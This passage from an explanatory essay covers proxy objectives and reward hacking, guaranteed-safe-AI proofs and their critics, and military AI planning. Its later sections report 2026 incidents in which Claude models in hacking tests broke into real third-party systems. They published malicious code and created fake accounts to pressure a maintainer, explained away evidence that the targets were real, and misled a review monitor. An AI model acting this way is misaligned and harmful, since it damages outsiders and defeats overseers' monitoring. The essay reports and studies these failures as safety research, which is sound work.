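But the adversary had advantages that few real opponents get. It played about a million training games against a program that never changed, and it could look up how that program's network would respond to any position. Losing did it no harm. Hezbollah had six years to prepare for Israel's air force, but it could not fight the same war thousands of times to see which defence worked. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, none had exploited these flaws, so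 an opponent without the adversary's advantages might well never have found them.

Using the attack took much less effort than finding it. Pelrine learned it from game records and used it to beat a program that the team did not run. An attacker could therefore find a weakness in a public program and then exploit it in a private one that shares it. This suggests that a military planning program would be similarly vulnerable if an enemy could obtain a copy, or a closely related program, and practise against it.

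Tseng and colleagues also suggested, but did not test, updating a program while an adversary is still learning to attack it, so that the target keeps changing. Human players already adapt as they play, and would probably not lose to the same ring many times in a row.

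## Objectives and safety guarantees that rest on an incomplete model

The rules of Go define winning exactly, so Wu never had to decide what KataGo should aim for. Most designers have to write the objective themselves, and they can write it only in terms that the agent's model contains. Suppose a model of a power grid leaves out the water pumps that run on it. A planner can search that model for a way to black out a city with the fewest resources, but cannot include protecting the water supply in the objective, so harm to the water supply does not lower a plan's score.

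Every proxy objective leaves things out, and one that omits a great deal can still be useful. But it is difficult to know how hard an agent can optimise it before the omissions start to matter.

### What happens to the things an objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes, and a person wants more of each. The person cannot write down the whole list, so the robot gets a proxy that counts only some of the attributes. Resources are limited, and each attribute has a minimum. The robot keeps raising the proxy as far as it can.

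The paper's first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so it would not have settled.

For example, let 10 units be split between x and y, with a true value of ln x + ln y. The logarithms mean that each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The proxy counts only x, and the robot starts at x = 2:

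| x (the proxy) | y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

Up to x = 5, the proxy and the true value rise together, so a designer who tested the robot only that far would think the proxy was good. Beyond x = 8, the person is worse off than at the start.

Reaching the minimum is not always harmful. If something stopped y from falling below 4, the robot would finish at x = 6 with a true value of 3.18, which is better than where it began. The second theorem gives the conditions for serious harm. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must have a long way to fall. For any chosen level, the true value will then end up below it if that attribute can fall far enough, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever algorithm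 the robot uses.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrated this with a content recommendation system. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy can include only two of these. The researchers tried every pair, and each time the true value ended up lower than at the start.

An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines proxies that give a small reward for an intermediate stage on the way to a goal. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 each time it reaches its goal, which takes 100 steps, so it averages 10 a step. If the proxy also gives 50, a twentieth of the reward for the goal, for each step spent at a halfway point, the agent will score highest on the proxy by staying there and never reaching the goal.

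### Changing the objective along the way

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered is to make the robot leave omitted attributes unchanged, so that any rise in the proxy is a real improvement. But in the example all 10 units are in use, so keeping y at 8 also keeps x at 2, and the robot can do nothing. They also thought it would be difficult for the robot to avoid affecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

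The other remedy is for the person to check the world at regular intervals and either replace the proxy or switch the robot off. This guarantees nothing by itself, because between checks the robot might sacrifice a huge amount of y for a tiny gain in x. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assumed an efficient robot, which reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for the proxy. The person should then put into the proxy whatever currently adds the most value per unit of resources. In the example, value rises at a rate of 1/x per unit of x and 1/y per unit of y. At x = 2 and y = 8, these rates are 0.5 and 0.125, so the proxy should count x. At x = 5 and y = 5, the rates are equal, and the person should stop the robot.

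This works only if the checks are frequent enough. A robot that moves one unit between checks cannot overshoot by much, but one that moves seven units goes straight from x = 2 to x = 9, where the true value is 2.20, lower than at the start. The person must also be able to see what is happening to y, and the robot must not interfere with the switch. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that combining both remedies leads to the best possible outcome, but only if the assumptions behind both hold.

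EBO's measures of effectiveness were supposed to allow similar corrections, though this comparison is an inference. Changing the objective could not, however, undo the bombing of a generator hall.

### Treating an objective as evidence

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes designers who write a proxy without knowing the particular environment in which the agent will use it. Formally, the proxy and the environment are independent given the designer's true reward. However, designers usually have some environment in mind, and an agent can make use of this.

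Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that an agent should treat its stated objective as evidence of what the designer wanted. The agent considers a set of possible true objectives and asks how likely the designer would have been to write the stated one under each. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, the method assumes that designers tend to choose a proxy that produces good behaviour, by their true standard, in the training environment. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true objective:

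P(true | stated) ∝ P(stated | true) × P(true)

Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot in a town that has roads and grass but no ice. The stated objective gives ice a penalty of 0, because the designer never thought about it. The true penalty is either 0 or 20, and the robot starts by giving each a probability of 50%. The robot would have behaved equally well in the test town under either value, so the stated 0 is no evidence about ice and the probabilities stay at 50%. Crossing a frozen pond therefore has an expected penalty of 10. If this shortcut avoids only 4 in other penalties, the robot should go round.

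Now suppose the town did have ice. A designer who thought ice harmful would probably have noticed the robot crossing it, so suppose the chance that the designer gives ice a cost of 0 is 5% if ice is harmful and 95% if it is harmless. The probability that ice is harmful then falls to 5% and the expected cost to 1, so the robot should take the shortcut. The same objective leads to different behaviour depending on whether the designer wrote it for a town with ice.

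*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the original experiments reduced reward hacking and that the agent avoids risk in unfamiliar situations. The agent can also ask the user about the states it is least sure of. But someone has to supply the set of possible objectives. If the agent's model has no variable for ice, none of those objectives can penalise ice, so the agent's uncertainty about its objective cannot include whether to avoid it.

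### When acting on a measure breaks it

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. Sometimes the cause is only noise, as when a target tops a long list because planners overestimated its value. Sometimes optimisation pushes the world into conditions where nobody has observed how the measure behaves, as happens near x = 9.9.

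In *causal Goodhart*, the planner's own action changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant gave the example of choosing sites for windmills from measurements of wind speed, when the windmills will slow the wind. Suppose a lone windmill produces 100 units, and each additional one lowers the output of every windmill by 2. A planner using the original measurements would expect 50 windmills to produce 5,000 units, but they would produce only 100, while 25 would produce 1,300. Repeating the measurements before construction would not help, because they were accurate, so the planner has to include the windmills' effect on the wind in the model.

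*Adversarial Goodhart* involves other people with goals of their own. In a well-known story that may not be true, the British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras to collect it. People can also exploit a measure without being offered a reward, because they know the planner uses it. By this definition, Hezbollah did so when it built decoy bunkers in full view of Israeli drones. The windmill planner only has to model the physics, but a planner facing adversarial Goodhart has to model how other people will respond.

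### How far a proxy can be trusted

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) tried to define what makes an objective a reasonable proxy. Few people would call it reward hacking when an agent does badly by maximising the exact opposite of what its designer wants, because that objective was never a plausible proxy.

The definition relies on a *base policy*, an ordinary way of behaving, such as typical human driving. A proxy is a reward that correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy reaches. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces less true reward than the base policy does. If the base policy in the earlier example is to stay at x = 2, moving to x = 7 raises the true value to 3.04 and so is not reward hacking, but moving to x = 9.9 is.

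One test used a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence a larger number of human drivers. The true objective was to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds went with shorter commutes. When an agent optimised speed, the correlation no longer held, and commutes became worse than under the base policy. The same pattern appeared in simulations of pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, and in training a language model from human feedback.

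Laidlaw and colleagues proved that an agent can safely gain from a proxy if it stays close enough to the base policy. The bound can be written as

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ

Both gains are in standard deviations of the rewards under the base policy, and ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. The χ² divergence measures how much the agent's situations and actions differ from those of the base policy. If χ² is 0.25 and the proxy gain is 0.4, a correlation of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125. With a correlation of 0.5 the bound is slightly negative, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement.

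Developers of language models already penalise a model for choosing different words from the original model. Laidlaw and colleagues argued for comparing the situations an agent reaches as well as its actions, because small differences in action can add up. A car that constantly steers slightly to the left will eventually be in the wrong lane. Penalising differences in situations gave better results on the true objective in all their environments.

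The bound is hard to calculate because ρ depends on the true reward, which designers usually cannot write down. The bound also assumes an environment that does not change in response to the agent. And staying close to familiar behaviour limits how much the agent can improve on it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious approach is to prove that an AI system's actions are safe before they take effect. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that testing cannot give enough assurance for powerful systems. For instance, a self-driving car's record of a million miles without trouble stops being a good guide to its safety once human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

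The proposal has three parts. The *world model* describes the world mathematically. The *safety specification* states, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. In one common design, a "gatekeeper" lets an output through only if it comes with a valid proof.

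Such a proof covers every case the model allows, which testing cannot do, but nothing outside the model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs about the software could still be correct, because the attackers used something the model left out.

Unlike an ordinary objective, a safety specification sets a limit that a system can fully meet, after which it has no reason to push further. In the 10-unit example, the specification "x and y are both at least 4" ensures a true value of at least 3.18 if all 10 units are in use. But "x is at least 4" is satisfied at x = 9.9, so proving that the system meets it would not protect y. Dalrymple and colleagues required the world model to include every future effect relevant to the specification, but this does not help if the specification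 itself omits something that matters.

They wanted the model to represent both Bayesian uncertainty, where it assigns probabilities to different possibilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where it gives a range of possibilities without assigning probabilities to them. They also offered a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If a proof covers n steps and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε per step, the specification should hold in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, that is about 90% over 100 steps but 37% over 1,000, so the guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows, much as the safe horizon limits how far ahead an agent can plan.

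People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubted that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and easy to interpret. They suggested listing everything a person might do and requiring the specification to hold in every case, without trying to predict what the person will do.

In a simplified example, a pedestrian stands 2 metres from a car's path and can run at 4 metres per second, so they could be in front of the car in half a second. Even if it reacts instantly, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop in that time only if it is travelling at 14 km/h or less. If the designer assumes that pedestrians always take at least two seconds to step out, the car can travel at 58 km/h, but the safety proof no longer covers someone who runs.

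The last safeguard is to check the model during use. A monitor hands control to a simpler backup system if something happens that the model doesn't allow. Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the proposal, described a version of this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The verifier proves only that the backup could still bring the system to safety over the next two steps or so, which is much easier than proving that the main controller will always be safe.

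Research on learned world models has moved in a similar direction. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) surveyed 163 works and concluded that accurate predictions alone do not show that a model is safe to use, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or feedback. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model while building a simpler symbolic version of it for formal checking, though this is still largely a research plan.

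### What the critics dispute

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the threats that matter are in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. The proof ruled out program failures from certain faults in the code, but it did not cover the landing. Dickson cited an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission failing, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

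Dickson's main example was a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that it cannot make anything harmful. Dickson argued that to predict what a new virus would do, scientists would have to simulate a whole human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Dickson also asked how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them was the one described in the proof. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that modelling DNA this way would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

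Supporters answered that they had proposed something narrower. Steve Omohundro said that a biosafety board would draw up a list of safe sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. This is much more feasible because the machine needs no model of the human body, but people still have to decide correctly what goes on the list. Ammann suggested checking whether any protein in a virus could help it enter a human cell. This check would also block some useful gene therapies, and it would miss dangers that do not depend on a virus getting into cells by itself, such as inserting DNA directly with gene-editing tools, which Dickson had mentioned.

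Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on a British programme in this field, objected that Dickson was wrong to say the proposal promised zero failures, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm. The correction is fair, but that probability would be calculated from a model, so it would be no more reliable than the model.

Ammann replied more generally that a model can be sound without being exact. A model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. Hatfield-Dodds thought it "risible" to claim that anyone could do this usefully for the properties that matter. In the pedestrian example, a model that allows people to do anything at all is sound but not useful, because a car relying on it could never move.

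Dalrymple and colleagues also argued that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because other people can then examine the assumptions, but it does not make the assumptions more likely to be true.

The two sides disagree less about where the method works. Ammann accepted that it suits fields with solid scientific foundations, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on the actions of individual people. Mattis had similarly distinguished power grids from societies in 2008, although the parallel is an inference.

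Hatfield-Dodds's strongest complaint was that supporters cite these well-understood fields to argue that the method is feasible, but cite powerful general AI to argue that it is necessary. In the post that Hatfield-Dodds was answering, Ammann had argued that securing critical software and infrastructure would reduce the damage a hostile person or AI system could do. That seems right, but it is a smaller benefit than a guarantee about the AI system itself.

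### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024 under Dalrymple. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* records that the agency later cancelled the next round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser,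 and Ammann took over as director.

Another reason for the change, according to Ammann's programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), was that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to build open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove that it is correct. It is due to finish at the end of 2027.

As of December 2026, ARIA is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, with targets ranging from software that contains AI agents to code used on millions of Android devices. Similar work has succeeded before, in an American military programme where verified software held up against sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard. Software is also much easier to model than a society, because its designers wrote the rules.

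The change of direction supports the critics' view that the original aim was too ambitious for the time available, although ARIA attributed it to the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics. The change does not show that the original method fails, because ARIA cancelled the larger trials on physical systems before they began.

Making proofs easier to produce will not settle whether the model and the specification are right. Ammann expects that people will have to concentrate on checking these two things as AI takes over the proving. The thesis also lists as unsolved Dickson's question of how to know that a proof describes the system actually in use. ARIA's call for further proposals requires teams to state which kinds of attack their proofs cover, and a separate red team will then try to break each verified system.

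## AI agents that treated real systems as a simulation in 2026

A guaranteed safe AI system would need a monitor to detect when the world stops matching the system's model of it. In 2026, several AI agents taking security tests had to detect this mismatch themselves and mostly did not. They got into real computer systems on the internet while writing that those systems were part of the test.

### Four intrusions during Anthropic's tests

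Anthropic tests the hacking ability of its Claude models before releasing them. In a common exercise, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a machine on a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The testers switch off the safeguards that normally stop a model from helping with attacks.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had accessed real systems at three organisations during exercises run with an outside firm, Irregular. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident in records that its first search had missed, and in September it published an assessment of all four. In each case the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed which systems were in scope.

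In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside computers installed it, all apparently run by security companies that check new software. The model then used credentials from one of these computers to enter a company's live database.

The exercise shut down an unreleased research model's target machine after 24 hours, and the model broke into an unrelated organisation's system while searching for it. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one and attacked it in four separate runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command did not work. It tried to give up seven more times, and also got into a third party's machine.

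### How the models explained away the evidence

Mythos 5 remarked that a website's defence against bots "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it wrote that carrying out its plan on the real internet would be unacceptable, and then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. When the security companies' computers installed its software, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

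To test whether the evidence was ambiguous, Anthropic showed each piece separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in about 1% of its steps, described it as part of the simulation in 72%, and did not address the question in the rest. Researchers also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Up to 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility shortly after it settled on its plan, but almost none did by the time it published the software.

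The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. Some of its evidence pointed to a simulation, but it labelled only 31% of the evidence as real, while a separate copy of the model labelled 66% as real. The research model concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking that company.

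Opus 4.7 wrote plainly that the website and its users were real. It wrongly assumed that it had permission, because it could reach the site from the exercise network and the names matched. When researchers asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had authorised it, it admitted every time that it did not have permission.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, since the models seemed to have honestly mistaken real targets for simulated ones. It withdrew this view in September, saying that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now judged the conduct misaligned because the models read evidence in ways that justified carrying on, which it called biased reasoning, and kept pursuing the task when this could cause harm, which it called recklessness. It also found that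 the models had kept to their assigned tasks and had not tried to hide what they did.

### A wrong picture or a disregarded one

Biased reasoning and recklessness can produce the same attack, but they need different remedies. Suppose an agent values finishing its task at b, thinks there is a probability p that its target is real, and gives a weight of w to harming a real target. It attacks if

b > p × w

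Let b be 10 and w be 100. An agent that puts p at 5% attacks, because b is greater than pw, which is 5. If somebody convinces it that p is 90%, it stops. But if w is only 8, the agent attacks even when it is certain that the target is real, so no evidence about the target will stop it. These models may not calculate anything like this, but the inequality suggests an experiment in which someone corrects the agent's belief about whether the target is real and sees whether it still attacks.

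The value of p may also depend on what the agent is trying to do. If training has rewarded it for finishing tasks, it may adopt whatever view of its situation lets it finish. If so, its mistakes should all favour continuing, and it should judge the same evidence much better when no task depends on the answer. The results with fresh copies of Mythos 5 fit this prediction. By inference, the effect would resemble model exploitation, except that the agent would create the error in its world model as well as exploit it.

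### What happened when Anthropic corrected the facts

Anthropic edited the records of the incidents and let the models continue from there. These are the results for Opus 4.7:

| Information added | Runs that went on to access the real company's site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
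| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Correcting Opus 4.7's misunderstanding of what it was allowed to do made a large difference, but more evidence that the company was real made almost none, since the model had already identified it as real.

The research model's mistake about what was real does seem to have affected its behaviour. When Anthropic replayed the point where it had recognised the real company, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of runs, so stopping the first time may have been lucky. When researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning stating that the situation was real, it backed off every time. It also always quit within four turns of finding its original target dead when it had a working command for ending the task.

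Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. Just before committing to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs with signs that it was, compared with about 11% without them. Yet it went on to act outside the exercise in about 45% of runs in both cases. This looks like disregard, although writing that something may be real is compatible with assigning that a fairly low probability. A line stating outright that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, but in 22% of runs the model then searched for a simulated place to carry it out.

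There is also weak evidence that Mythos 5 represented its situation more accurately than its written reasoning suggests. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that its operators would not read them, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic also used a tool that describes a network's internal activity in words. In 19% of the steps where the model described its surroundings as simulated, the tool's descriptions included signs that the surroundings were real. These descriptions can be false, and Anthropic did not treat the result as decisive.

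### The UK AI Security Institute's replay

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also had an incident in July 2026. It had deliberately given the models internet access, as was then its normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

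In August the institute was still uncertain how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people, according to its technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. To try to find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulator with no internet connection, as described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

On a long task, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and removed misleading words, such as "persona" for the maintainer. They then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, with up to 50 turns per run. In separate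 runs, they asked the model directly whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was out of scope.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16 clarifications, it continued with the attack in every run, counting runs in which it only prepared one. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three runs out of 25.

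This is much stronger evidence of disregard than Anthropic's experiments provided. The model could state the relevant facts when asked, but they did not change what it did. Similarly, Blue's staff in Millennium Challenge had accurate notes on Red's couriers but did not act on them. However, the model's answers do not show that it considered those facts while working, and failing to consider them would have the same effect on its choice as giving them no weight. Depending on the model tested, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

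Mythos 5 also kept giving bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting that conclusion. For instance, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. It also argued that a fair exercise must have a solution, so its own plan must be the intended one. Some less capable Claude models made fewer of these errors, so lack of ability does not explain them well.

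The position of the information may partly explain why one plain sentence stopped Mythos 5's plan at Anthropic when 16 clarifications did not stop it at AISI. Anthropic's sentence was in the latest output, while AISI's clarifications were in a summary followed by many more turns of work. In another Anthropic experiment, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% if it had come three turns earlier.

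One limit of the replay is that it was a simulation, so a model that detected this was correct. Another is that it started in the middle of an attack, which may have made models more likely to continue. The gap between models' answers and actions also depended partly on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked after saying that attacking would harm real people. When models were asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

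### Results for newer models

AISI also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were. Anthropic built its own version of the problem, which the model could solve only by going out of scope. The table gives the share of AISI's runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the share of Anthropic's runs in which it took any severely harmful action. Models with GPT in their names are from OpenAI, and a dash means that Anthropic did not report a result.

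| Model | AISI: attempted delivery | Anthropic: any severe action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | – |

Anthropic's rates are higher partly because it counted less advanced steps, such as faking an identity, and because the AI running its test was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Both sets of results show a large improvement after Mythos 5. But the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say whether the newer models were better behaved or better at recognising the test. If they were better at recognising the test, they might still attack when they do not suspect one.

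GPT-5.5's score of zero is not very reassuring, because when it held back, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles rather than harm. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its score of 32% may overstate how often it would attack real people.

### What follows for correcting a world model

Opus 4.7 responded when Anthropic corrected its beliefs about what it was allowed to do, while the research model responded to a correction about what was real. In AISI's replay, Mythos 5 mostly ignored facts about the maintainer but usually obeyed a direct prohibition. This suggests that its choices depended more on orders than on harm to outsiders, though a prohibition is also harder to misread. If an agent's objective gives little weight to harm to outsiders, much as a proxy omits some attributes, then proving to the agent that the outsiders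 are real will not protect them.

The remedy in that case is to change what the agent is trying to do. Some of Anthropic's early training exercises set the model an impossible task and rewarded it only for accepting that the task was impossible. Anthropic left these exercises out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now thinks this was probably a mistake. A version trained with a wider set of such exercises was less biased in its reasoning, averaging 2.8 on a ten-point scale of bias, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Rewarding the model for stopping also improved how it read evidence, as one would expect if the drive to finish had been distorting its interpretation, although the exercises may also have taught it to read evidence better in general.

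Until training is more reliable, developers also depend on monitors, which can be misled by a model's false belief that its actions have no real effects. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI model that reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it concluded from Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the messages, actions and results, it flagged about half.

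## AI in military planning in 2025 and 2026

American military staffs plan operations with Claude language models, and models from the same family misjudged their surroundings in the 2026 security tests. US forces also used AI heavily in their air campaign against Iran, eighteen years after General Mattis dropped EBO for assuming too much predictability. Planners with these tools might come to believe that a bigger model can predict an enemy after all. They might also choose targets so quickly that they stop asking what the strikes will achieve, which looks like the more serious danger in the Iran campaign.

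### Computer models of whole countries

Researchers tried to automate the prediction of social effects well before language models existed. PMESII models simulate how a country's political, military, economic, social, information and infrastructure systems change over time, whereas SoSA only mapped the connections in those systems. *The Role of PMESII Modeling* (Kott and Morse, 2016) describes tools that can follow hundreds of variables week by week for years, which even a large team of analysts could not do in a practical time.

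Kott and Morse acknowledged that these models are incomplete, hard to combine and hard to validate. They wanted planners to treat the results as an aid to judgement. A model might reveal a side effect that an analyst had overlooked, or prompt experts who disagree with it to state their unnoticed assumptions. They also observed that users who reject a result at first often accept it after tracing how the model reached it. This helps if the model includes something the user missed, but it could also lead users to accept a wrong model.

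In 2009 a US government organisation used several PMESII models to plan help for Country-Y, Kott and Morse's name for a friendly country threatened by an insurgency. Five teams worked on the ten-year plan. Blue planned for the intervening nations and the local government, Red planned for the insurgents and other opponents, and Green reacted as different parts of the population might. A modelling team ran the software, and a White team of experts judged what would happen.

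In each phase, Blue, Red and Green planned several years ahead. The modellers entered the plans and calculated their effects to the end of the ten years. The White team considered these predictions, then wrote its own account of events, which could differ from them. When it decided the situation had changed significantly, everyone planned again from that point. If the models' predictions for the previous phase had differed greatly from the experts' judgement, the modellers could adjust the models before going on.

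This was a better design than ONA's in at least one respect. People played Red and could change its plans in every phase, whereas ONA's database had no separate entry for the adversary's reaction. Kott and Morse compare the procedure to model predictive control, the frequent replanning that helped AI agents with imperfect world models. In their example, an international mission plans 18 months ahead and revises the plan every three months.

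But the study compared the models with expert opinion, because the events they forecast for Country-Y had not happened yet. If the experts and the modellers share a mistaken belief about why villagers support the insurgents, their forecasts will agree and both will be wrong. Adjusting a model to match the experts mainly makes it reflect their beliefs more closely. The organisers reported that the study met its objectives, but they wanted a baseline for later planning, so meeting those objectives does not show whether the forecasts were accurate.

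### What current systems do

Much of today's military AI is used for narrower tasks. The Maven Smart System, which runs on software from the company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources to identify and rank targets. In the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan describes Claude as an extra reasoning layer inside Maven. Lattice, a system from the company Anduril, combines data from sensors.

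These systems save a lot of work. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) cites a report that a section of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps now does with 20 people what took significantly more people during the Iraq War. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. The head of Air Force special operations said that intelligence which used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach a cockpit now takes two or three seconds. A crew that hears about a missile battery that quickly has a better chance of avoiding it, and this benefit does not depend on predicting what a foreign leader will do.

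Staffs also use AI to draft plans. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental tool that generates courses of action, the alternative plans a staff presents to its commander. Drafting these is closer to EBO than sorting intelligence is, because every course of action assumes something about how the enemy will respond.

### Thirteen thousand targets

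The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and their opening strikes killed the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. AI helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report cited in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). US Central Command put the total at more than 11,000 in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) of 28 March and raised it to more than 13,000 on 6 April.

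The White House's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) gave American forces four aims: destroy Iran's ballistic missiles and the factories that made them, destroy its navy, end its support for armed groups abroad, and ensure that it never acquired a nuclear weapon. Vice President JD Vance called the fate of the regime "incidental". The first two aims are physical effects, but the last two also depend on what Iran's leaders decide later, because a government that survives can rebuild.

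In the Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026), General Dan Caine said that American forces had destroyed about 80% of Iran's air defences, sunk more than 90% of its regular fleet and, with Israel, attacked about 90% of its weapons factories. About 4,000 of the targets had appeared only after the aircraft took off. Fast processing should help most with targets like these, which aircrews hunting Scuds failed to hit in 1991. But a strike on a decoy would also add to the count of targets hit. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said that the military had achieved "every single objective".

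Iran had responded to the attack by blocking most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow way out of the Persian Gulf. It accepted a ceasefire on 8 April and in June signed a memorandum meant to end the war, so its behaviour did change for a time. Fighting resumed on 8 July. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US strikes on Iran strengthen Trump's options for new escalation, officials say* that the Americans then bombed Iran for about two weeks to try to force the strait open.

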